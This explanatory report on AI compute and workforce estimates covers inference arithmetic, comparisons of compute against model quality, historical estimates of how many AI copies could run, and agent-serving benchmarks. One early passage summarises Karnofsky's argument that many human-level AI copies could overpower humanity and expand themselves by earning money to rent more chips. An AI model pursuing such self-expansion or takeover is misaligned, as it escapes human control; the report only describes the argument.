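# Compute Stock and the Amount of AI Labor an Actor Can Command

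## The claim that compute sets the size of an AI workforce

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but each copy must run on specialized chips to do any work, and it occupies part of those chips while it runs. Some analysts conclude that the amount of AI labor a company or state can command depends mainly on its compute stock, meaning the working AI chips it can use at a given time, owned or rented, weighted by their performance. Others think the quality of the model matters more, because weaker models can't do some tasks no matter how many copies are running.

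### What a running copy uses

Developers use compute on a model in two ways. Training is the long calculation that sets the model's numerical parameters. Inference is running the finished model to do work. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) trains on tens of thousands of chips at once. One running session of the trained model, called an instance or copy, needs only a few dozen chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Many instances can share those chips.

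Epoch AI calls this the train-once-deploy-many property. Educating a person produces one worker, but a company can train a model once and run as many copies as the chips will hold. It can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone would spend on training one person. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise describes the cost of reaching a given level of quality as fixed and the cost of deployment as rising with use.

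Models process text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, the chips perform about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each one the model uses for that token. They also have to fetch parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers a model with a trillion parameters, where reading all of them once moves about 500 gigabytes. Doing that for a single user would be very wasteful, so operators group sessions together, and one read serves hundreds of them on a rack of 72 chips. Each session still needs its own calculations and its own working memory, which grows with the length of the text, so long jobs take up more of the hardware than short questions do.

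Most of the labor in dispute would come from agents, which are instances that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser, without a person directing each step. The number of concurrent agents for a set of chips is how many agents the chips can serve at once at an acceptable speed.

### The accounting

A single division gives the number of copies an actor can run:

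concurrent instances = (compute stock × share used for inference × utilization) ÷ (compute per token × tokens per second per instance)

Above the division sign is the useful calculation that the actor's chips perform each second. Below it is the calculation that one instance needs each second. A second formula turns copies into labor:

labor = instances × hours × human hours of work done per instance hour

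Analysts usually state the compute stock in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100e by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A Google TPUv7's peak rate is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. A developer can use much more or less compute than it owns, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records the two separately. H100e is also only a rough measure of the capacity to run agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while peak 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. Li's index also accounts for memory and communication between chips, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview explains, and H100e leaves both out.

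The share of compute used for inference is well below one, since developers also need chips for training and experiments. Epoch AI put it at about 44 percent in its count of OpenAI's "digital workers". Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect a share near that level, arguing that a developer that can shift compute freely between the two uses should spend comparable amounts on each. In some of the larger forecasts, a company trains a digital researcher on a huge cluster and then runs millions of copies on the same chips. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay in Inference Magazine, objects that the company would then have no chips left to train the successor.

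Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 percent for OpenAI's inference. Chips often wait for data from memory, and long texts make the wait worse.

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100e and uses half of them for inference at 10 percent utilization. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so the company has 10^19 useful operations per second for inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. If each token takes 300 billion operations and each instance produces 35 tokens per second, the company can run about 950,000 instances at once.

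Epoch AI used two yardsticks to convert tokens into human labor. The first is the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second comes from software tasks timed by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. On those tasks, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Running around the clock, the invented company's instances match 12 million people working eight-hour days by the first yardstick, and between 360,000 and 3.6 million by the second. The chips are the same in every case, so the 33-fold spread between the highest and lowest figures comes entirely from the conversion between tokens and human work.

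Working hours matter less, but they also inflate the totals. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count each agent's working time as equal to that of about 4.2 employees before considering speed or quality.

One term in the first formula nearly drops out. An operator who halves the speed of every instance can run twice as many, each doing half as much per hour, and total labor stays roughly where it was. (Only roughly, because slower service lets more sessions share each read of the parameters.) Putting the two formulas together leaves:

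labor per hour = useful compute per hour ÷ compute needed for one human hour of work

So a count of agents is not very informative without their speed. The compute needed for an hour's work, which is the divisor, is more informative, and it is falling. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

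Compute appears in the first formula. Per-instance capability, meaning how difficult a task one copy can complete and how reliably, affects the last factor of the second. A more capable model wastes fewer tokens and abandons fewer attempts, so each instance hour yields more human hours of work. If the model cannot do a task at all, that factor is zero, and the size of the compute stock makes no difference.

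Published totals of AI labor tend to hide the tasks that AI cannot do. They count worker-equivalents, each of which is the amount of AI activity equal to one full-time human worker on tasks the AI can do. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, separates the share of tasks that AI can perform (the "extensive margin") from the number of digital workers available for those tasks (the "intensive margin"). A count of worker-equivalents measures only the intensive margin, so a company could have ten million of them and still be unable to hand over one whole job to AI.

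### A weak claim and a strong one

The statement that compute decides who has more AI labor can mean two things, and the evidence needed for each is very different.

The weak version of the claim covers actors with similar models. An hour of AI work then takes about the same compute for each actor, so the ratio of their labor equals the ratio of their useful compute. This is almost plain arithmetic, but it can still fail if the actor with more chips spends them on training or leaves them idle. Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a country's number of "AI employees" depends on its chips. This is mostly the weak version, since he starts by expecting Chinese models to match American ones.

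The strong version of the claim is that differences in compute outweigh differences in model quality, so that an actor with ten times the chips commands more AI labor even with the worse model. For any given task, this is true if the ratio between the two compute stocks is larger than the ratio between the amounts of compute the two models need for an hour of that work. Both ratios have to be measured, so arithmetic alone cannot settle the question.

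The rival view is that much of the work that matters is beyond a weaker model, however much compute it has. This view rests on Nick Bostrom's distinction in *Superintelligence* between collective and quality superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats scaling up AI systems and forming large collectives of agents as separate possible paths to a system more capable than large human organizations.

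Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the US and China, favors quality, ranking the intelligence of a country's models above adoption, global distribution and political resilience. But it also says that intelligence alone is not sufficient, and that compute is essential both for training the best models and for serving them to users. The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about which tasks matter.

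### Ten times the compute against the better model

Suppose actor A can run 10,000 agents, and actor B, with a tenth of the compute, can run 1,000. The two models use the same amount of compute per agent and work at the same speed. A's model gets each step of a task right 98 percent of the time, and B's gets it right 99.9 percent of the time. One wrong step ruins the task, and each agent makes one attempt.

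| Steps in the task | Tasks A finishes | Tasks B finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,171 | 990 |
| 100 | 1,326 | 905 |
| 200 | 176 | 819 |
| 500 | fewer than 1 | 606 |

A leads on tasks shorter than about 120 steps, and by a wide margin on much shorter ones, so the strong version of the claim is right for those tasks. At 500 steps the rival view is right for all practical purposes, even though A's model can do each individual step. If each project consisted of nine short tasks and one 500-step task, A would finish many short tasks but almost no projects, unless people did the long tasks.

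These results depend mostly on the assumption that one wrong step ruins the whole task. If A can check each step with little compute and repeat the bad ones, an error loses one step instead of the whole task, and A finishes nearly ten times as much as B at every length in the table. Programming often allows such checks because the agent can run the code, but advice on a merger mostly doesn't. If A cannot check even the finished product, it is worse off than the table suggests, because it does not know which 176 of its 10,000 attempts at the 200-step task are correct.

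B's model may get its reliability by reasoning at five times the length, in which case B can run only 200 agents. They finish 164 of the 200-step tasks, slightly fewer than A's agents do, and the crossover moves out to about 204 steps. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, makes the general point that when performance depends on extra inference compute, a developer can serve fewer copies of each new model at once. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that the first systems to outdo top human experts may need so much compute to run that there will be far fewer of them than earlier forecasts implied. Even then, he adds, their owner might do better to use less compute per task and complete more tasks. He expects efficiency gains to end the scarcity quickly, perhaps within three months.

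The table favors A by giving each of its 10,000 agents a separate task. If A needs one answer soon, its agents have to divide a single problem among themselves, and they run into the parallelization penalty, the loss in output per worker when more workers are put on the same problem at once. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would.

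### Increasing returns

In practice, an actor uses the same chips to improve its model and to run copies of it, although the example treats model quality and the number of copies as separate resources. Epoch AI's article on the train-once-deploy-many property shows why this favors actors with large compute stocks.

The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that with a given model, twice the inference compute yields twice the output, because the actor runs twice as many copies. The second is that training and inference can stand in for each other. A developer can train less and make up the difference at inference, for instance by sampling many answers and keeping the best, or it can train a model more heavily so that it needs less compute to run. Write T for training compute and I for inference compute. If cutting T by a factor of x requires x^c times as much I to keep output level,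 then any pair of T and I is worth as much as a minimal model running on I × T^c of inference. By the first assumption, output is then proportional to that quantity:

output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer that spends 10^26 operations on training and the same on inference can double its output by doubling inference, and double it again by doubling training. It then gets four times the output from twice the total compute. Human economies get a similar benefit from growth, because more people means more researchers and better technology, but they still have to educate each worker separately.

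On these assumptions, actor A, with ten times B's compute stock and the same split between training and inference, would produce a hundred times B's output. A would normally have the better model too, so B's position in the example is somewhat unusual and needs an explanation from outside the formula, such as better algorithms or better data. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, also weaken the link between compute stock and model quality. An actor can download a good model without having to train it. The clearest case of the weak claim is two actors running the same downloaded model, because only inference compute then makes a difference between them.

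Increasing returns do not go on forever. Training and inference can usually be traded for each other only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that the result still holds if the ratio of T to I stays within a fixed band where the trade works. A firmer limit is that every product takes some minimum of computation, and beyond some amount of training a model stops getting better at the task. The formula also ignores the fall in prices as output rises.

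Epoch AI also applied the formula to a toy economy in which AI systems make chips and all output goes into making more chips. Growth in this economy keeps accelerating because each doubling of the compute stock brings both more workers and better-trained ones. The toy economy also relies on the first assumption, that twice as many copies do twice as much work, which Epoch AI lists among the toy economy's unrealistic features.

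## Early counts, from training clusters to seven million digital workers

The first estimates of the size of a future AI workforce started from the training run, because there were no useful agents to measure. A developer that has just trained a model still has the chips it used. Rough figures for the compute needed to train the model and to run one copy are enough to estimate how many copies those chips can run.

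### Counting from the training run

Holden Karnofsky made this argument on his blog in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and he wanted to show that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower them by weight of numbers. His inputs came from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had used the human brain as a guide to how much compute a human-level AI would need. Karnofsky supposed that such a system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second:

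10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The compute used for training could also run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times as many copies as Intel or Google has employees, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regarded this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip. He thought the total could quickly reach billions.

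The division gives an amount of running time, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on the cluster's speed. If training took 100 days, the same cluster could run about 1.2 billion copies at a time.

Oddly, this method implies that the harder a human-level system is to train, the more copies of it can run on the first day, because the developer needed a bigger cluster to train it. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 for the compute needed to run one copy was a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. Using her estimate for that input alone would cut his count to about 30 million, but he points out that using her central assumptions throughout would raise it. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper applied the idea to a single company, which they thought could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold once its AI could fully replace its employees.

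Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, did the calculation for GPT-4, a model that people could already use. He assumed that training it took 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, which implies a cluster performing 3 × 10^18 useful operations per second. At 10^12 operations per token, the cluster could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each.

For some models with published parameters, the chips' measured output can replace the theoretical operation counts. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. An H100 running that model for many users together can produce about 2,000 tokens per second. If each copy needs 40 tokens per second, the cluster can run:

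24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies

This holds only for short texts. An H100 has 80 or 90 gigabytes of memory, so 1.2 million copies would have less than two gigabytes each, and the model's parameters take up part of that. Memory could be a much tighter limit for a larger model. If a model had 100 trillion parameters and each session's working memory were 1 percent of the model's size, holding a million sessions in memory would take on the order of ten million H100s.

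### Forecasting the cost of a token

There is a simple reason why training clusters can run so many copies. Training a model on text takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while generating a token takes about two. A cluster that kept up the same utilization could therefore generate tokens at three times the rate at which it processed them in training:

tokens per second = 3 × training tokens ÷ training time in seconds

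The size of the model cancels out. A 100-day run on 300 billion tokens, roughly the amount that OpenAI used for GPT-3, leaves behind a cluster that can generate about 100,000 tokens per second, however large the model is. A bigger training run yields more copies only if the developer also trains on more text or finds a cheaper way to run the model. (Keeping up the same utilization is optimistic, because chips spend more time waiting for memory when they generate text.)

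Forecasts for future models therefore depend on how the compute needed per token changes. The table shows how many copies of a model its training cluster could run at 5.3 tokens per second, a typical human reading speed. The training run would last 100 days and use 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's.

| Compute needed per token | Operations per token | Copies |
|---|---|---|
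| Grows in proportion to training compute, starting from GPT-3 | 2 × 10^17 | 20,000 |
| Grows with the square root of training compute, starting from GPT-4 | 3 × 10^13 | 130 million |
| Stays at GPT-4's level | 3.5 × 10^11 | 12 billion |

The first row is unrealistic, since developers train larger models on more text. Davidson's forecasts were close to the second. He assumed that each generation of GPT would have ten times the parameters and training data of the last, so he expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, favored something like the third in 2024. He had noticed that GPT-4 cost users less than GPT-3 had at its release, and he expected a developer with human-level AI to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. The last two rows differ by a factor of almost 100, although they assume the same cluster and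 reading speed. In 2024 nobody could tell which was more accurate, because the model did not exist yet.

Early counts also had to convert copies of a model into a number of people, and mostly did so using the speed at which people handle words. The Llama 3 cluster's 48 million tokens per second match the output of about 41 million people typing, the pace of 9 million people reading, or 4.8 million people at Davidson's rate of ten tokens per second, which was meant as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. These comparisons don't measure whether the tokens accomplish anything. If a model needs 100 tokens where a person needs one, each of these figures falls by a factor of 100, and there was little evidence about that ratio when the early counts were made.

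### A country of geniuses

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." In his definition, which he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The resources used to train it can run millions of copies, which he says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or the physical world may limit it.

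The speed estimate is based on the observation that AI systems in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A person takes about two minutes to read 500 words, and an average typist takes nearly ten minutes to type them, so the range is about right for how quickly AI systems handle text. It is less informative about how quickly they finish a job, because a model may write many pages of reasoning to reach a result that a person would reach in a few lines.

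Amodei published no calculation of the total. Even one million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed would match 10 to 100 million people, before counting longer working hours. In the 2026 essay, he asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. If the headcount doesn't already include the tenfold speed, they would do as much thinking as 500 million people at ordinary speed. The phrase is best read as an illustration, and it can't help decide whether numbers or quality matter more because Amodei's definition includes both.

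It also gives the whole training cluster to the copies. That leaves no chips for other users or, as Inference Magazine objected, for training a successor. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* estimates that about 60 percent of chips would likely go to customers, 30 percent to training the next model and 10 percent to experiments, but calls these numbers extremely rough guesses. On that split, a developer could give its own AI workers a large share of its chips only by turning customers away or slowing its research.

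### A million copies on 6 percent of the compute

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) included this competition for chips in its calculation. Romeo Dean wrote it as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. He expected the world's compute stock to reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, with the leading developer using 15 to 20 percent of it. That developer would use 6 percent of its compute, about a million H100e, to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments. Dean kept the share for running researchers low because adding more would only worsen the shortage of compute for experiments.

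Even so, Dean arrived at about a million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. His quarterly table gives lower figures for the last quarter of 2027 (600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second), but those are averages, so the higher figures presumably describe the end of the quarter. He equated 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that humans think at ten words per second. A million copies at that speed would match 50 million people thinking without a break.

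Dean measured the chips for this job by memory bandwidth, which is how fast they can read data from memory, rather than by peak calculation speed. For each new token, loading the model's parameters and the session's working memory usually takes a chip longer than the calculation. His method also shows how many fewer copies a developer can run if each one runs faster.

He considered 1,000 future inference chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and able to read 720 terabytes per second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes. If the operator wants as many copies as possible, each chip holds its own set of parameters and has about 11 terabytes left for working memory, enough for 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens. Producing one token for every session means reading 16 terabytes, which the chip can do 45 times a second. The 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per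 second each.

If the operator wants speed, it can spread one set of parameters over ten chips and serve only ten sessions with them. Each copy then produces 1,350 tokens per second, but there are only 1,000 copies.

The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. Halving the speed and doubling the number of copies may leave total labor roughly unchanged over a narrow range, but clearly not over the full range between these extremes. A forecast that multiplies the largest possible number of copies by the highest possible speed will overstate the workforce, because a cluster that can run a million copies at ordinary speed cannot run a million at top speed. Dean avoided this error by choosing settings between the two extremes.

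His result still depends heavily on the AI 2027 scenario, in which the average model in use shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027 while becoming far more intelligent, because AI researchers keep finding better algorithms. Dean says the sections on compute use and agents depend far more on the scenario than those on chip production. His near-term projection for chips held up well. He projected that the leading developer would use an average of 1 million H100e in 2025. In autumn 2025, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total at about 1.1 million.

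### From OpenAI's chips to tokens

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how much labor OpenAI could already get from its chips using GPT-5, its newest main model at the time, rather than a future model. They call the estimate a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. They published it on October 3, 2025 in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter for individual authors' opinions, which Epoch AI as a whole does not necessarily endorse.

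Denain and colleagues used reporting by The Information, a technology news site, to estimate OpenAI's compute stock at 1.1 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44 percent of this stock, or 480,000 H100e, was available for inference. At full speed, these chips would perform roughly 8 × 10^25 8-bit operations a day. Denain and colleagues used a figure of about 10^25, which implies a utilization of around 12 percent.

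OpenAI had not published GPT-5's size. The figure of 100 to 600 billion operations per token rests on the authors' guess that it used 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives:

10^25 ÷ (1 × 10^11 to 6 × 10^11) ≈ 17 to 100 trillion tokens per day

The authors round this to a range of 10 to 100 trillion.

A second estimate, based on actual usage, served as a check on the first. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, so it was probably handling about 4 billion by September. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models brings the total to 20 trillion. This method avoids the guesses about utilization and model size, but it depends just as much on the assumed message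 length. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Google reported that its models processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. This is only a rough comparison, because the count may include text the models read as well as text they wrote.

Another check, based on token prices, is less reassuring. Denain and colleagues price GPT-5's output at $10 per million tokens. At that price, 19 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $69 billion a year, roughly five times the $14 billion in revenue that Dean had projected for the leading developer in 2025. A likely explanation is that much of the traffic was free or came from smaller, cheaper models, in which case not every token in the usage figures represents GPT-5-quality work.

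The compute figure also measures what the chips could produce, while the message count measures what customers were already receiving. To run millions of digital workers on the same chips, OpenAI would have had to take much of the capacity away from people using ChatGPT.

### From tokens to workers

Denain and colleagues converted tokens into workers in the two ways described earlier. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000, the number of tokens in a day of human thought, gives about 80 million workers. Using the token counts from METR's software tasks instead gives 2.4 to 24 million.

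The METR figures supply some of the evidence that the earlier counts lacked. A person thinks through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, and GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many to do an hour's work on those tasks. That ratio does not hold for every task. Denain and colleagues point out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think through, which is one reason they kept both measures.

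Their combined estimate has a median of 7 million digital workers and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is very close to the midpoint of the METR range on a logarithmic scale, about 7.6 million. So the thinking-speed yardstick, which alone would give a starting estimate of 80 million, seems to have had little effect on the median, though it probably helps explain why the interval reaches so high.

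The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom. These are the main assumptions behind that spread:

| Assumption | Range | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute stock | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100e | 1.75-fold |
| Utilization during inference | 5 to 30 percent | 6-fold |
| GPT-5's active parameters | 50 to 300 billion | 6-fold |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 30,000 to 1 million | 33-fold |

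A better count of OpenAI's chips would hardly have narrowed the estimate. Data from inside the company could have settled chip utilization and model size, but the largest uncertainty, the number of tokens needed for an hour of work, would have remained. That number varies by task, so no single value is correct for the whole economy.

Utilization also depends on the task, because long texts slow the chips. The paper notes that a more sophisticated estimate could count memory bandwidth directly, as Dean did. Researchers have since measured how many agents a chip can serve, and in October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for all the world's chips.

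Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer, and hundreds of times the combined staff of the frontier developers, which Denain and colleagues put at around 10,000. But the world's working population is about two orders of magnitude larger, and they conclude that 7 million workers would be too few to drive explosive economic growth, even if each could fully replace a person.

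### Dividing by a brain

An older method divides the available compute by the amount a human brain is thought to use, instead of counting tokens. The usual figure for the brain comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software.

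Carlsmith's most trusted method starts from signals between brain cells. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times per second. Multiplying the two gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal, which produces a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Estimates from simple models of neuron firing fall within the same range. He put the probability that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations per second below 10 percent.

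OpenAI's 10^25 operations per day come to about 1.2 × 10^20 per second. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, that equals 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. The article then mistakenly describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, which is only 60 to 70 times as large. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million or more, and the article's subtitle says that OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions" of digital workers. The ratio and the subtitle may both be left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

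Even a factor of 60 overstates the gap, because the brain calculation counts brains running day and night, while each digital worker represents a person working eight hours a day. Counted in eight-hour days, OpenAI's 116,000 brains become about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20.

That gap is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation a brain requires. At the low end of Carlsmith's main range, 10^13 operations per second, OpenAI could run 12 million brains around the clock, more than Epoch AI's 7 million workers. At the high end, 10^17, it could run about 1,200. If a brain needed 10^21, OpenAI's inference chips could not run one.

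Carlsmith also presented 10^15 as probably enough, not as the minimum. He compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge to see whether you have enough to build a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Anyone who divides by 10^15 assumes that every AI worker needs that much.

Epoch AI's median implies that a digital worker uses about 5 × 10^13 operations for each second of its working day, a twentieth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Carlsmith's figure is meant to cover every cognitive task a brain can perform, while Epoch AI based its token estimates on tasks that GPT-5 could do. The gap therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 was 20 times as efficient as a human mind. A machine built for a narrow task can need very little computation, as a pocket calculator does when it replaces a person doing long division.

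The method covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do, because a task it cannot do with any number of tokens has no token count to use in the division. Denain and colleagues expect the count to become more meaningful as AI learns to do more kinds of work. Eventually it might understate economic impact, because it leaves out the value of tasks that no human could perform.

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies instead counts full replacements for people, because he assumed each copy could do more or less any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Nobody had built such a system when he made the estimate.

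## How many agents one data center can run

Early counts mostly divided a cluster's calculation speed by the number of operations a model needs for each token. In 2026, two groups began replaying recorded agent sessions on real hardware to measure how many sessions a chip could serve at once. The number varies greatly with the chip and with how much text each agent must keep in context, and calculation speed explains only part of the variation.

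### Reading and writing

A chip handles each request in two stages. During prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel. During decode, it writes its reply one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the chip saves its intermediate results for every token instead of recomputing them. Engineers call these saved results the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" in it.

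Epoch AI modeled both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Suppose that 100 sessions each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. At the hardware's advertised speeds, the two stages take this long:

| Stage | Time for calculation | Time for moving data to and from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| Decode | 50 ms | 918 ms |

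In prefill, the chips fetch the parameters from memory once and use them on all 800,000 input tokens, so calculation speed sets the limit. In decode, they fetch the parameters again for each of the 1,000 tokens in a reply, so the limit is memory bandwidth.

This is why operators serve many sessions in one batch. A session alone on the rack would get about 1,150 tokens per second, and that would be the rack's total output. With 870 sessions, each still gets about 770 tokens per second, and the rack produces around 670,000. Beyond 870 sessions, a larger batch doesn't raise the total. Operators use the idle calculation time during decode to prefill the next batch, so the chips are already calculating all the time, and each additional session only slows the others.

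Real racks fall short of these figures. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their advertised calculation speed and 30 percent of their memory bandwidth. It estimated realistic output at 400,000 tokens per second. That figure includes speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This can triple decode speed but does not speed up prefill, so the overall speedup is 1.6 to 2 times.

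### Long contexts

Coding agents usually send far more than 8,000 tokens, because each request contains the instructions, the files and tool results the agent has collected, and the earlier steps of the task. Epoch AI also modeled inputs of 25,000 and 128,000 tokens. Dividing its totals by the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips they cover gives the output of an average chip:

| Input per request | Output tokens per second, per chip | Sessions per chip at 35 tokens per second |
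|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 5,900 | 168 |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,800 | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 150 | 4 |

Making the input 16 times as long cuts the number of sessions by a factor of 40, because the chip has to process 16 times as many tokens and relate each one to more earlier text.

The table is too pessimistic for most agents because it assumes that the chip reads the whole input again for every request. An agent's next request is usually the previous one with a little added at the end. If the KV cache is still in memory, the chip can skip nearly everything it has already read. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measured this on sessions that staff at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, ran with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and found that chips could take more than 95 percent of the input from the cache.

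Keeping the caches in memory then becomes the problem. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache but still needs about 35 kilobytes per token, or 9 gigabytes for a session of 262,000 tokens. After loading the parameters, a GB200 rack has room for about 46,000 sessions of 8,000 tokens but only 1,400 sessions of 262,000 tokens, or about 20 per chip.

Bandwidth can be an even tighter limit. To write 35 tokens per second, the chips have to read the session's entire 9 gigabytes 35 times a second. Epoch AI found that chips achieve 30 percent of their advertised bandwidth in practice. At that rate, the rack could keep up with about 480 such sessions, or seven per chip. Speculative decoding might raise that to around 20 per chip, since the model then produces several tokens for each read.

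The recorded sessions were long enough for this to matter. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request in the AgentX tests had 88,000 tokens of input, and one in ten had more than 272,000. The median reply was only 413 tokens. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips ran 384 sessions at once and found 91 percent of their input in its fast memory. A server with eight of the slightly older B200s, running only 196 sessions, found 73 percent in fast memory and had to fetch nearly another 20 percent from slower memory.

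A B300 has 50 percent more memory than a B200, but the B300 server held about twice as much context, 43 million tokens compared with 22 million. This is probably because the parameters take up the same space on both servers, so all of the extra memory can go to sessions.

Two chips with equal peak calculation speed can therefore support very different numbers of agents. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) adds that agent workloads vary widely in how much calculation they need relative to memory bandwidth and capacity. A chip that performs well on short support chats may perform badly on a coding agent that has been running for hours.

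### Counting agents on real chips

The first benchmark to report agents per chip came out on June 12, 2026. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, describes how it works. The testers recorded coding agents fixing problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns. They replay the recordings on the hardware, simulating many agents working at once. They double the number of agents until the system becomes too slow, then search between the last two numbers for the exact limit.

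Service is too slow if it misses either of two targets. At the lowest of the three service levels, three quarters of requests must get at least 20 tokens per second, and replies to 95 percent must start within ten seconds. The higher levels require 60 and 180 tokens per second, with shorter waits.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000. These inputs are much shorter than those in the AgentX recordings. The simulated agents replace each tool call with a pause as long as the real call would take, typically about one second.

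Artificial Analysis also reports agents per megawatt, since many data centers can get more chips but not more electricity. The benchmark counts only the power drawn by the chip and its attached memory, not the power used by the network, the cooling, and the processors that run the tools.

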